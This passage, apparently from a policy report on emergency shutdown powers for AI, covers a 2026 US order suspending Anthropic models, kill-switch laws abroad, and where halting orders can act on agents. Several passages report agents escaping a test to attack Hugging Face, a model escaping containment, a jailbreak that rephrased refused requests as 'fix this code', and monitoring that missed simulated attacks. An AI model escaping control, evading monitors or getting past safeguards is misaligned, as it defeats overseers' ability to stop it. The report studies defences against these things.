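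Regular practice has the weakest evidence, mainly because the available results describe performance in tests. It probably helps, since an official who sent a closure last month should be quicker than one who has to find the password. But drills also carry risk. An unannounced drill led to Hawaii's false missile alert. A town should therefore start with the training system and announced exercises, and try surprise drills only when its staff can reliably tell the training system from the live one.

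## Legal powers to limit or stop a deployed AI system

Officials can rehearse an order only if a law allows them to give it. California has such a law for driverless cars, but the United States has none for AI agents or the models they run on. When the federal government wanted Anthropic to take two AI models offline in June 2026, it used export controls.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests to it that looked like hacking attempts. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organizations that defend computer systems.

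| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials about a way round the safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By telephone, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The written directive arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
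| 26 June | The government lets listed organizations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

The times for 11 and 12 June come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The 90-minute period comes from one unnamed source at Anthropic, who said the caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. It would have ended at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the written directive arrived, so it was an informal demand rather than a legal deadline.

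Users lost access about four hours and 40 minutes after the directive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other staff spent part of the evening talking to officials, so the delay doesn't show how quickly the company can switch off a model.

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to have a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

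Lutnick may have wanted the order to make the model unavailable to everyone, although it named only foreigners. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening. Amodei said the order meant that Anthropic couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is right, a company that could identify its foreign users could have complied by blocking only them and still not have done what the government wanted.

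Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. In a letter on 26 June, he cited "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to organizations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He didn't mention any change for Fable in the letter, Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models after a review of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

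In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier. In more than 99 per cent of cases it blocked the technique Amazon had reported, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

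Anthropic replied on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the technique had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It did not think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and it argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

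Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. By her account, the researchers asked Fable to review code with known or deliberately planted flaws for security problems. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code". It did, and they turned the result into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same.

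The government has published no technical finding that contradicts this, so Anthropic's account of what the researchers found is more convincing. It is less clear whether a short pause was reasonable. On the Friday afternoon, officials couldn't know whether a trick that worked on harmless flaws would also work on dangerous ones. Even thezvi, who considers the order absurd, thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued its case. He suggests settling the matter by giving testers real code with a flaw that only Mythos had managed to exploit, and seeing whether the trick gets them further with Fable than with weaker models. Such a test would probably take only a few days, but Fable was unavailable for more than two weeks.

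### Whether export law covers a chatbot

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation needed for a new rule. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it doesn't publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter controlled access to the models as well as the models themselves.

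Bloomberg printed the directive on 16 June, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, although Perez describes it as unpublished. The directive relied on Part 744 of the export regulations. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), in a letter to the department, identifies the section as 744.22, which concerns technology that foreign military intelligence could use.

The first of two open legal questions is whether anything left the country. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the provider's servers, and the user abroad receives only text. Export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover it. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export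 Precedent* points out that the rules were built for single transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a model answers anyone at any time.

The other question is whether the order could apply worldwide. According to thezvi, section 744.22 deals with use in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's letter applied to the whole world. The government could answer that a hacker in China can easily pretend to be in Canada, which would be a good reason for a worldwide order but doesn't show that Congress authorized one.

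No court has decided either question, because Anthropic obeyed and negotiated. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible, while thezvi guesses that Anthropic would win if a judge agreed to hear the case. Most companies would probably also settle, because a lawsuit takes months and they would lose customers every day. The next recipient of such a letter will know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

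### Powers written for AI

Three legislatures have enacted or considered powers that fit AI better than export law does, and a British MP has proposed one.

| Power | Who may act | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | In force |
| Korea, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
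| US AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a listed type of incident | Bill in a House subcommittee in October 2026 |
| UK amendment | The government | A dire emergency | Proposed in May 2026; no report of its adoption |

**The European Union.** Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but Perez explains that the Commission's only choice is whether to make one. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

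The article sets no deadline for the Commission or the provider. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission must let the provider respond to its findings before it imposes a fine. This process suits a model that has become too risky over several months. In an emergency, the Commission could skip the dialogue and send a request the same day, but if the provider refused, the fine would come long afterwards.

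Under the AI Act, a national authority can order the operator of a dangerous AI system to correct or withdraw it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar control, but only the people overseeing the system can use it, and no public authority can order them to do so.

**South Korea.** Under a provision dating from 2020, the head of a central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The official doesn't have to wait for an accident or prove that the company broke a rule.

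But the science minister may only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company could therefore receive a lawful request it cannot carry out, and it is unclear whether that would count as good cause. The trigger also leaves out financial harm, so it wouldn't cover agents emptying bank accounts. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every agency and no office is responsible for preparing for it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds only funding for research into how to carry out such a shutdown.

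**The United States.** Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to congressional records. Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" invoke an export law in June, according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The sponsors were also responding to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July. AI agents in an internal test of hacking skills had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from.

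The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Under the text that Lieu submitted to the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

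- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

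The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to act "as soon as practicable", save the model's weights and activity records, tell its users where possible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check compliance by inspection or from the company's data. California's geofencing law provides for neither confirmation nor verification.

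The bill's triggers fit less well. The June order came after researchers persuaded a model to fix some code. Nobody died, the model didn't resist a shutdown, and it did what its users asked. On a plain reading, the bill wouldn't have authorized that order, although its sponsor cites the order as a reason to pass it. The Hugging Face attack is a better match, but OpenAI could argue that it began in structured testing. The department would answer that a test ends when the agents leave the controlled environment, which seems the better reading. Congress should settle this question before an attack happens.

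The revenue rule also has a gap. It counts what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a model released in June would have earned nothing the year before, and its maker could claim to be exempt.

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A provider earning $50 billion a year from the service the government wants stopped would take in about $137 million a day. The fine would take 15 per cent of that, so paying it would be cheaper than obeying. The European maximum for the same company, 3 per cent of turnover, is $1.5 billion, which the American fine would reach only after 75 days. The bill also allows the government to seek a court order, which would probably be a more effective threat than the fine.

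The bill had one cosponsor and was still in a House subcommittee when Perez wrote in October. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

**The United Kingdom.** In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Several other MPs supported it. The bill was still going through Parliament in July. The amendment is unusual because it covers data centres, which the government could turn off even if the company running a model refused to cooperate or couldn't be found. Turning off a data centre could also cut off service to all its other customers.

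### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez searched forty laws, standards and company policies for provisions that let an authority order an AI system stopped, oblige a company to stop one, or require the company to build in the means to do so. He found binding provisions of this kind in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

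The test is generous enough to include California's law, which requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels on AI-generated content. It also includes the Chinese measures, which are partly about illegal content. Only the European, Korean and Vietnamese laws target a running system, and no public authority can use that part of the European law. Korea and Vietnam are therefore the only places in the survey where an official can order a running AI system to stop. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete. It lets the competent agency require a temporary suspension after a serious incident and gives developers and providers their own duty to act.

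None of the seven laws fully specifies how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart. China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots partly address preservation by requiring providers to keep records when they stop a service because of a major security threat. Restarting has received the least attention. In June the government and Anthropic improvised a restart procedure that included a fix, a government review, and access for a few organizations before the public.

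Perez chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with the technical standards and company policies that operate beside them. He says the list doesn't cover every country and probably omits some instruments that meet his criterion. He used unofficial translations of the Chinese and Vietnamese laws.

Perez's choices about what to include affect the headline figure in both directions. The forty include 13 very similar American state laws on companion chatbots and 12 international texts, standards and company policies, few of which could bind anyone. Without these 25, the result is seven out of 15, so stopping provisions are less rare among general AI laws than "seven of forty" suggests. But Perez also left out laws about existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. This excludes section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which has a two-minute deadline, shorter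 than any set by the seven.

The survey also counts what laws contain, not how officials have used them. An unused power may be useless, as Perez suspects of Korea's, or no emergency may have called for it.

### The danger of misuse

A government that can halt an AI service within minutes could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, silence a service that embarrasses it, or help a competitor. The June order gave critics some evidence for this fear. Officials complained to reporters that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although that order's process for reviewing new models was voluntary. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in a separate dispute, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

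An administration official gave Axios a more respectable explanation, that no other company's model was as capable as Mythos. Both motives may have played a part, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. That uncertainty is itself harmful, because a company that fears a secret letter may give way on matters unrelated to safety. One person familiar with the events told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever someone reports a flaw, given that all software has flaws.

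Governments have a longer record of shutting down internet access than of shutting down AI systems. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet and mobile companies to suspend service, and most of the country went offline overnight. Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. Such orders have since become common. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or elections, and some to stop students from cheating in exams.

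India is the most useful case for AI law because it is a democracy with courts and written safeguards. Its 2017 rules allow officials to suspend the internet only in a public emergency or for public safety, and require them to give reasons and send every order to a review committee. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that governments must publish these orders and may not make suspensions indefinite. The national government then limited each order to 15 days.

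The results have been poor. In 2021 the state of Rajasthan cut off mobile internet to prevent cheating in an exam for teachers, which is hard to call an emergency. The same year, a parliamentary committee found that neither of the two responsible ministries kept records of shutdowns. In 2023, after ethnic violence broke out, the state of Manipur blocked mobile internet for most of seven months by issuing a new short-term order each time one expired.

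Halting one AI service would usually do less harm than cutting off the internet, because people could still talk to each other and use a competing service. Officials might therefore use the power more readily. India's record of internet shutdowns shows that an expiry date achieves little if the official who wrote the first order can renew it without new evidence. It doesn't prove that safeguards are useless, since nobody knows how many shutdowns there would have been without them.

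The best argument for Lieu's bill is that governments will find some way to act in a crisis, even without a shutdown law, and a statute can at least set conditions. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. In June, the government had no AI shutdown law and halted the models with an instrument that Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the "fastest and least answerable" it had. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly argues for a standard process with proportionate remedies.

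### Safeguards that work in minutes

Supporters of a halting power usually offer four safeguards: a narrow trigger, automatic expiry, published reasons and fast review. Perez proposes versions of all four. The June order largely lacked them. It had no end date, and its reasons were secret. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

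Each safeguard takes time, and officials may have only minutes to issue an order against a fast-moving attack. The safeguards should be judged by how much of each one officials can complete before the order takes effect.

| Safeguard | Before the order takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | The official names the condition that applies | A reviewer checks the evidence |
| Automatic expiry | The order states when it ends | It ends unless someone independent renews it |
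| Published reasons | One sentence to the company | A public statement within a day or so |
| Fast review | Nothing | A judge hears the company within hours |

An expiry date is the only safeguard that doesn't delay a halt, and it limits the damage from a bad order more than any of the others. If a groundless halt costs the public $5 million an hour, one that expires after four hours costs $20 million. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no end date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the Secretary takes up to five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. A five-day halt would cost $600 million, and one as long as June's, about 18 days, would cost more than $2 billion.

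Four hours may be too short if the attack is still going on, so the official should be able to ask for more time before the order expires. That request should go to a judge or another body outside the department, and it should include evidence that wasn't in the first request. India's rules lack this outside review, since its review committees consist of government officials. A court would need a judge on call at night, as courts already have for urgent search warrants.

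Officials can act within minutes only if they can tell that quickly whether a legal trigger has been met. "At least ten deaths" is clear, but it is met too late to prevent those deaths. "At least $100 million of damage" may take accountants months to establish. An official can judge Korea's "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies" at once, but can also interpret it too broadly. A law could allow a narrow limit for a few hours, such as blocking one function or a set of accounts, under a broad trigger, and require a strict trigger for a full halt. Lieu's bill lists such graded measures, but it lets the Secretary order them only after an incident has occurred.

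The duty to consult could also cause delay. Three senior officials have to speak to each other before an order is issued under the bill, and one of them may be unreachable. Even the Palisades commanders, who were all working on the same fire, took 42 minutes to turn a request into orders. The bill should name deputies who can act and let a duty officer impose the narrow limit alone.

Publishing the reasons for an order is harder, because explaining how agents are breaking into a bank may help other attackers do the same. But the government can publish the order's existence, legal basis, scope and end time without revealing the technique, and it could give the technical details to the judge and the company. On 12 June, Anthropic's engineers could have started work on a fix sooner if the 1 p.m. caller had told them what the problem was.

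When an order must take effect within minutes, even a fast court review has to come after the company obeys. This is acceptable only if the order lasts a short time. The court must also be willing to test the government's evidence, but judges often defer to officials on national security. A technical expert attached to the court could help, for example by running thezvi's experiment or a similar one.

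Officials could avoid these safeguards because the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't repeal the export rules. A future Commerce Secretary who found the Act's triggers too strict or its reviews too burdensome could send another letter like Lutnick's. Congress should state that the Act's power is the only way to order an emergency halt of an AI service, and leave export controls to cover the transfer of model weights abroad.

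## Where an order could take effect on AI agents

An order to limit AI agents has to name an action instead of a road. A company then has to find a place in its software where it can refuse that action.

Suppose hospitals in a region discover that hundreds of scan appointments have vanished from their shared booking system. Patients, doctors' surgeries and the hospitals all use AI agents to manage appointments. Agents seem to have made the cancellations, but nobody knows which agents or why. At 9 a.m. the regional health office bars all AI agents from submitting changes to the booking system for six hours. Agents may still look up appointments, and people may still change them. The order has a valid signature and a legal basis.

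### The path of one booking change

A patient asks her agent to move a scan from Tuesday to Thursday. The deployer's program sends her request, with a list of tools the agent may use, to a model server, the computer that runs the model. The model returns text that names a tool, such as "cancel booking", and gives the details the tool needs. The program passes this text to a tool gateway, software between the agent and outside services. The gateway attaches a credential (a password or digital key) and sends the change to the booking system. The program sends the result back to the model, which produces the next step.

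An order could take effect at each stage. An agent may also have an identity, a label that other systems use to recognise it, and the model server is in a data centre that somebody can switch off.

| Enforcement point | Who controls it | Narrowest limit | What else may stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | Model provider or its host | Requests that a filter recognizes | Unrelated work by the same model | Other providers, private machines |
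| Customer account or session | Model provider or deployer | One customer or one run | The customer's other tasks | Accounts that nobody has linked to the bookings |
| Agent identity | Whoever issues or checks it | One agent or type of agent | That agent's other work | Agents without an identity |
| Credential | Booking system or deployer | The actions one key allows | Anything else that uses the key | Agents with another key |
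| Tool gateway | Deployer or its supplier | One action in one service | Little, if the rule is precise | Agents that use another route |
| Booking system | Hospitals or health office | Changes from agents | Ordinary software that resembles an agent | Agents that resemble people |
| Data centre | Owner or cloud company | A group of servers | Other customers' services | Other data centres, private machines |

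A capable system may act against an attempt to stop it, so the office should rely on controls that the agent can't alter.

### Model servers and customer accounts

A model provider can stop an agent by refusing its next request, because the agent needs the model's output to choose each step. A change the model has already requested may still go through. Refusing a request can take seconds, but deciding which requests to refuse takes longer. If an order covers hospital appointments, for example, a filter has to identify the relevant requests from context, because one deployer may call its tool "cancel_booking" and another "update_record".

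The provider can also suspend a customer's account or end a session (one continuous run of an agent). This takes seconds or minutes once the provider knows which account to suspend. But a software company may serve hundreds of surgeries through a single account, and suspending it would also stop their agents from drafting letters and ordering supplies. The provider may not know which accounts reach the booking system. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, the companies that build systems on their models, and deployers.

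A deployer knows what its own agents do and can stop them, but it can't stop other deployers' agents. The consultant Alex Goryachev points this out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026) and advises companies to settle who can shut down what before they sign a contract. A health office could likewise ask who can shut down an agent when it lets a company connect one to the office's booking system.

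### Identities and credentials

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and co-authors propose shared technical systems and protocols outside the agents themselves, similar to the shared methods the web uses to prove that a site is genuine. These systems would establish who is responsible for an agent's actions, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm.

An agent ID would identify a particular agent and carry information about it. Identity binding would link the agent to a legally accountable person or company. An agent channel would separate agents' traffic from other traffic, and a rollback would undo an agent's actions.

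These would make the health office's order much easier to carry out. The booking system could close the agents' channel and leave the patients' website open. The office could look up the company behind each agent that had cancelled a scan, and a rollback could restore the appointments. But an agent without an ID that logs in with a patient's password would look like the patient to the booking system. As with closure feeds, companies would probably adopt IDs faster if they got benefits such as quicker access to appointments in return.

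Officials can now find little published information about the safety of deployed agents or how to stop them. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents in which 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and most developers said almost nothing about oversight or ways to stop them. Perez also describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys a stop order from an impostor is as dangerous to a hospital as one that can't be stopped.

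Credentials already exist, so an order could use them sooner. The booking system can cancel an agent's key, or reduce its permissions so that the agent can read appointments but not change them. How quickly this works depends on how the system checks keys. If it looks up every key in a list of cancelled ones, the change takes effect almost immediately. If it checks only whether the key has expired, the agent can keep using the key as before until it expires.

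Suppose keys last an hour and the hospitals stop renewing them. As with polling, the average wait is half the interval, so the average key works for another 30 minutes. If agents submit 1,000 changes an hour, about 500 will still get through. Ten-minute keys would let through only about 83. But if patients have given agents the passwords they use themselves, cancelling those passwords locks out the patients too.

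### The tool gateway and the booking system

A tool gateway can apply the order almost word for word, because it handles the action itself. A rule might look like this, in an invented format:

```json
{
  "order_id": "booking-0093",
  "applies_to": "ai_agents",
  "service": "regional-hospital-bookings",
  "deny": ["create", "change", "cancel"],
  "allow": ["read"],
  "start": "2026-11-09T09:00:00-08:00",
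  "end": "2026-11-09T15:00:00-08:00"
}
```

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

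One gateway can apply the rule within seconds, but the health office may have to reach several hundred deployers, some of which have no gateway. A shared format would help, as it did for road closures. The office could also order gateways to hold each change until a person approves it. This milder limit would let urgent bookings through, but people who have to approve hundreds of changes soon stop reading them.

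The booking system receives every change, whichever provider's model produced it. If its operator has built a switch to block AI agents, the operator can stop their changes within minutes. This may not require an order to an AI company, because a hospital can generally decide which software may alter its records. If there is no switch, programmers may need days to add one safely, and until then the operator can only block all users or none.

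The July attack on Hugging Face shows the advantage of acting at the target. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own agents. During those four days, a government would not have known which provider to send an order to.

The target can't block every route, however. If agents can make telephone calls, they might ring the appointments desk when the booking system refuses their changes, so the staff who answer need to know about the order too.

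### Data centres and chips

The owner of a data centre can cut its power or network connection in minutes, but this would be a crude way to protect hospital bookings, because the same building may also run a bank's website or the hospitals' own records. It also might not stop the agents, because a large provider can serve the same model from several data centres, and its software may automatically send the agents' requests to another one.

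*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers these controls for a much larger emergency. In its "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, governments act only after AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. They first deal with the immediate emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. They might shut the chips off or allow only work they can verify. Possible controls include switches that disable chips, limits on the connections between them, and measurements taken outside a data centre that indicate what kind of work it is doing.

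The paper, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grades how ready each measure is. Data-centre controls get the highest grade, which means that no technical obstacle prevents them. Working out which data centres to monitor gets a medium grade. Controls built into chips, software controls and limits on personal computers get the lowest. The paper calls these grades preliminary. A high grade doesn't mean that anyone has the legal power to use a control or a rehearsed procedure for doing so.

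Officials would need to know where the chips are before they could shut them down. The paper rates shipment tracking as ready, but rates chips that securely report their own location as far from ready. It also recommends securing model weights and limiting the release of powerful open models, because no provider can withdraw a copy running on someone's private machine.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should need a valid licence to operate, Axios reports. Some of the technology exists, but it would have to resist sophisticated attempts to bypass it. If chips renewed their licences monthly, refusing a renewal could take weeks to have any effect. Daily renewal would be faster, but a fault in the licensing office could then disable thousands of systems that were working properly overnight.

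### One order sent to different places

The effect of the health office's order depends on where the office sends it. As an invented example, suppose AI agents submit 1,000 booking changes an hour, or 6,000 over the six hours.

| Source of the model | Share of agents' booking changes | Changes in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 40% | 2,400 |
| Provider B | 25% | 1,500 |
| Provider C | 15% | 900 |
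| Small providers | 12% | 720 |
| Private machines | 8% | 480 |

Booking changes are a tiny part of what these models do. If one in 500 agent tasks at each large provider is a change to a hospital booking in the region, Provider A's agents carry out 1.2 million tasks there in six hours, including 2,400 booking changes. Agents from the three large providers together carry out 2.4 million tasks in that time.

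The large providers could use a filter instead of halting everything. Suppose it recognizes 90 per cent of booking changes and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of other tasks. Suppose also that 90 per cent of agents' changes reach the booking system through a data connection for software, and the other 10 per cent come through the patients' website and look like changes made by people. Ordinary scheduling software also sends 100 changes an hour through the data connection, and people make 3,000 changes an hour on the website.

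| Where the order takes effect | Agent changes blocked | Agent changes missed | Other activity blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A halts all agents in the region | 2,400 (40%) | 3,600 | 1,197,600 agent tasks |
| All three large providers halt all agents | 4,800 (80%) | 1,200 | 2,395,200 agent tasks |
| All three large providers use a filter | 4,320 (72%) | 1,680 | 23,952 agent tasks |
| Booking system closes the data connection | 5,400 (90%) | 600 | 600 changes by ordinary software |
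| Booking system refuses all changes | 6,000 (100%) | 0 | 18,600 changes by people and ordinary software |

Closing the data connection is the best choice here. An order to Provider A blocks only 40 per cent of the booking changes, and stops 499 unrelated tasks for each change it blocks. Coverage may be lower in practice because customers can switch providers. If a quarter of the blocked changes are made through another provider instead, coverage falls to 30 per cent.

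The filter greatly reduces the collateral harm, but it would still wrongly block 23,952 tasks, some of which could matter more than a hospital appointment. The providers could help with the 600 changes that come through the website. If those changes have the same mix of models as the rest, the filter would catch 72 per cent of them, or 432, leaving 168 and bringing total coverage to about 97 per cent. The office would have to judge whether stopping those 432 changes justified blocking almost 24,000 other tasks.

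If the operator can't close the data connection immediately, it could refuse all changes for half an hour while staff set up the narrower block. That would stop about 1,550 changes by people and ordinary software. Leaving the whole system closed for six hours would stop 12 times as many.

The ranking depends on the harm having a single target. If the same agents were sending fraudulent invoices to thousands of businesses, the office couldn't ask every business to block them, and an order to the large providers would make much more sense. An order to a provider is also better if the fault lies in one company's model and affects many services. The office should therefore choose the enforcement point based on whether the harmful actions share a model, an account, a key or a target.

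### How fast OpenAI stops its own models

OpenAI has published several figures for how long it takes to stop its models. They measure different things, but all of them describe the company halting its own work, and none measures how quickly it could comply with a government order.

The longer figures come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face attack. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system flagging the activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These rules apply to training and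 tests in which advanced models use tools, and to any use of the Astra model with tools.

On 2 September, OpenAI wrote to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Goryachev says the letter also gave the 30-minute limit for verifying an alert, while The Next Web (2026) seems to take the figure from OpenAI's public account. The limit does not include the time the shutdown takes after verification.

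In November the company described a faster system for that last stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. The monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the server checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because servers keep a temporary copy of these permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove it.

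| Published time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (a target) | Monitoring surfaces suspicious activity | The system issues an alert |
| 30 minutes | Staff receive a highest-priority alert | Staff rule out a breach or pause the activity |
| 35 seconds | Someone decides to stop a job | The model's output stops |

If each stage took its maximum time, the output would stop just over an hour after monitoring flagged the activity, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the total. Agents in the hospital example would submit about 1,000 changes in that time. As with the fires, detecting and deciding could take much longer than carrying out the order.

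The clocks also leave out any time before monitoring detects a problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. OpenAI said its own system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but a company that already knows about an attack can easily overestimate how well it would have detected it without that knowledge.

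During an incident on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). That is five times the 30 minutes staff are supposed to have. Staff may have expected the job to stop automatically and not checked whether it had. A company should therefore record when the last output appeared and show that time to the person who gave the order.

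The 35-second figure can't simply be applied to a public service. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, treats research, internal use and public release separately, and the figure is for research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's public services run on a more centralized system that also has ways to take a model offline, but the company doesn't seem to have published how long that takes. A research job also has an ID that staff can look up, whereas the health office's order covers an action by unknown customers, whom the provider would first have to find.

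Control Room also blocks all output if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This is sensible for research, where a false stop mainly wastes time and money. In a public service, a fault in the same design would cut off every hospital that uses the model.

### What was missing in past incidents

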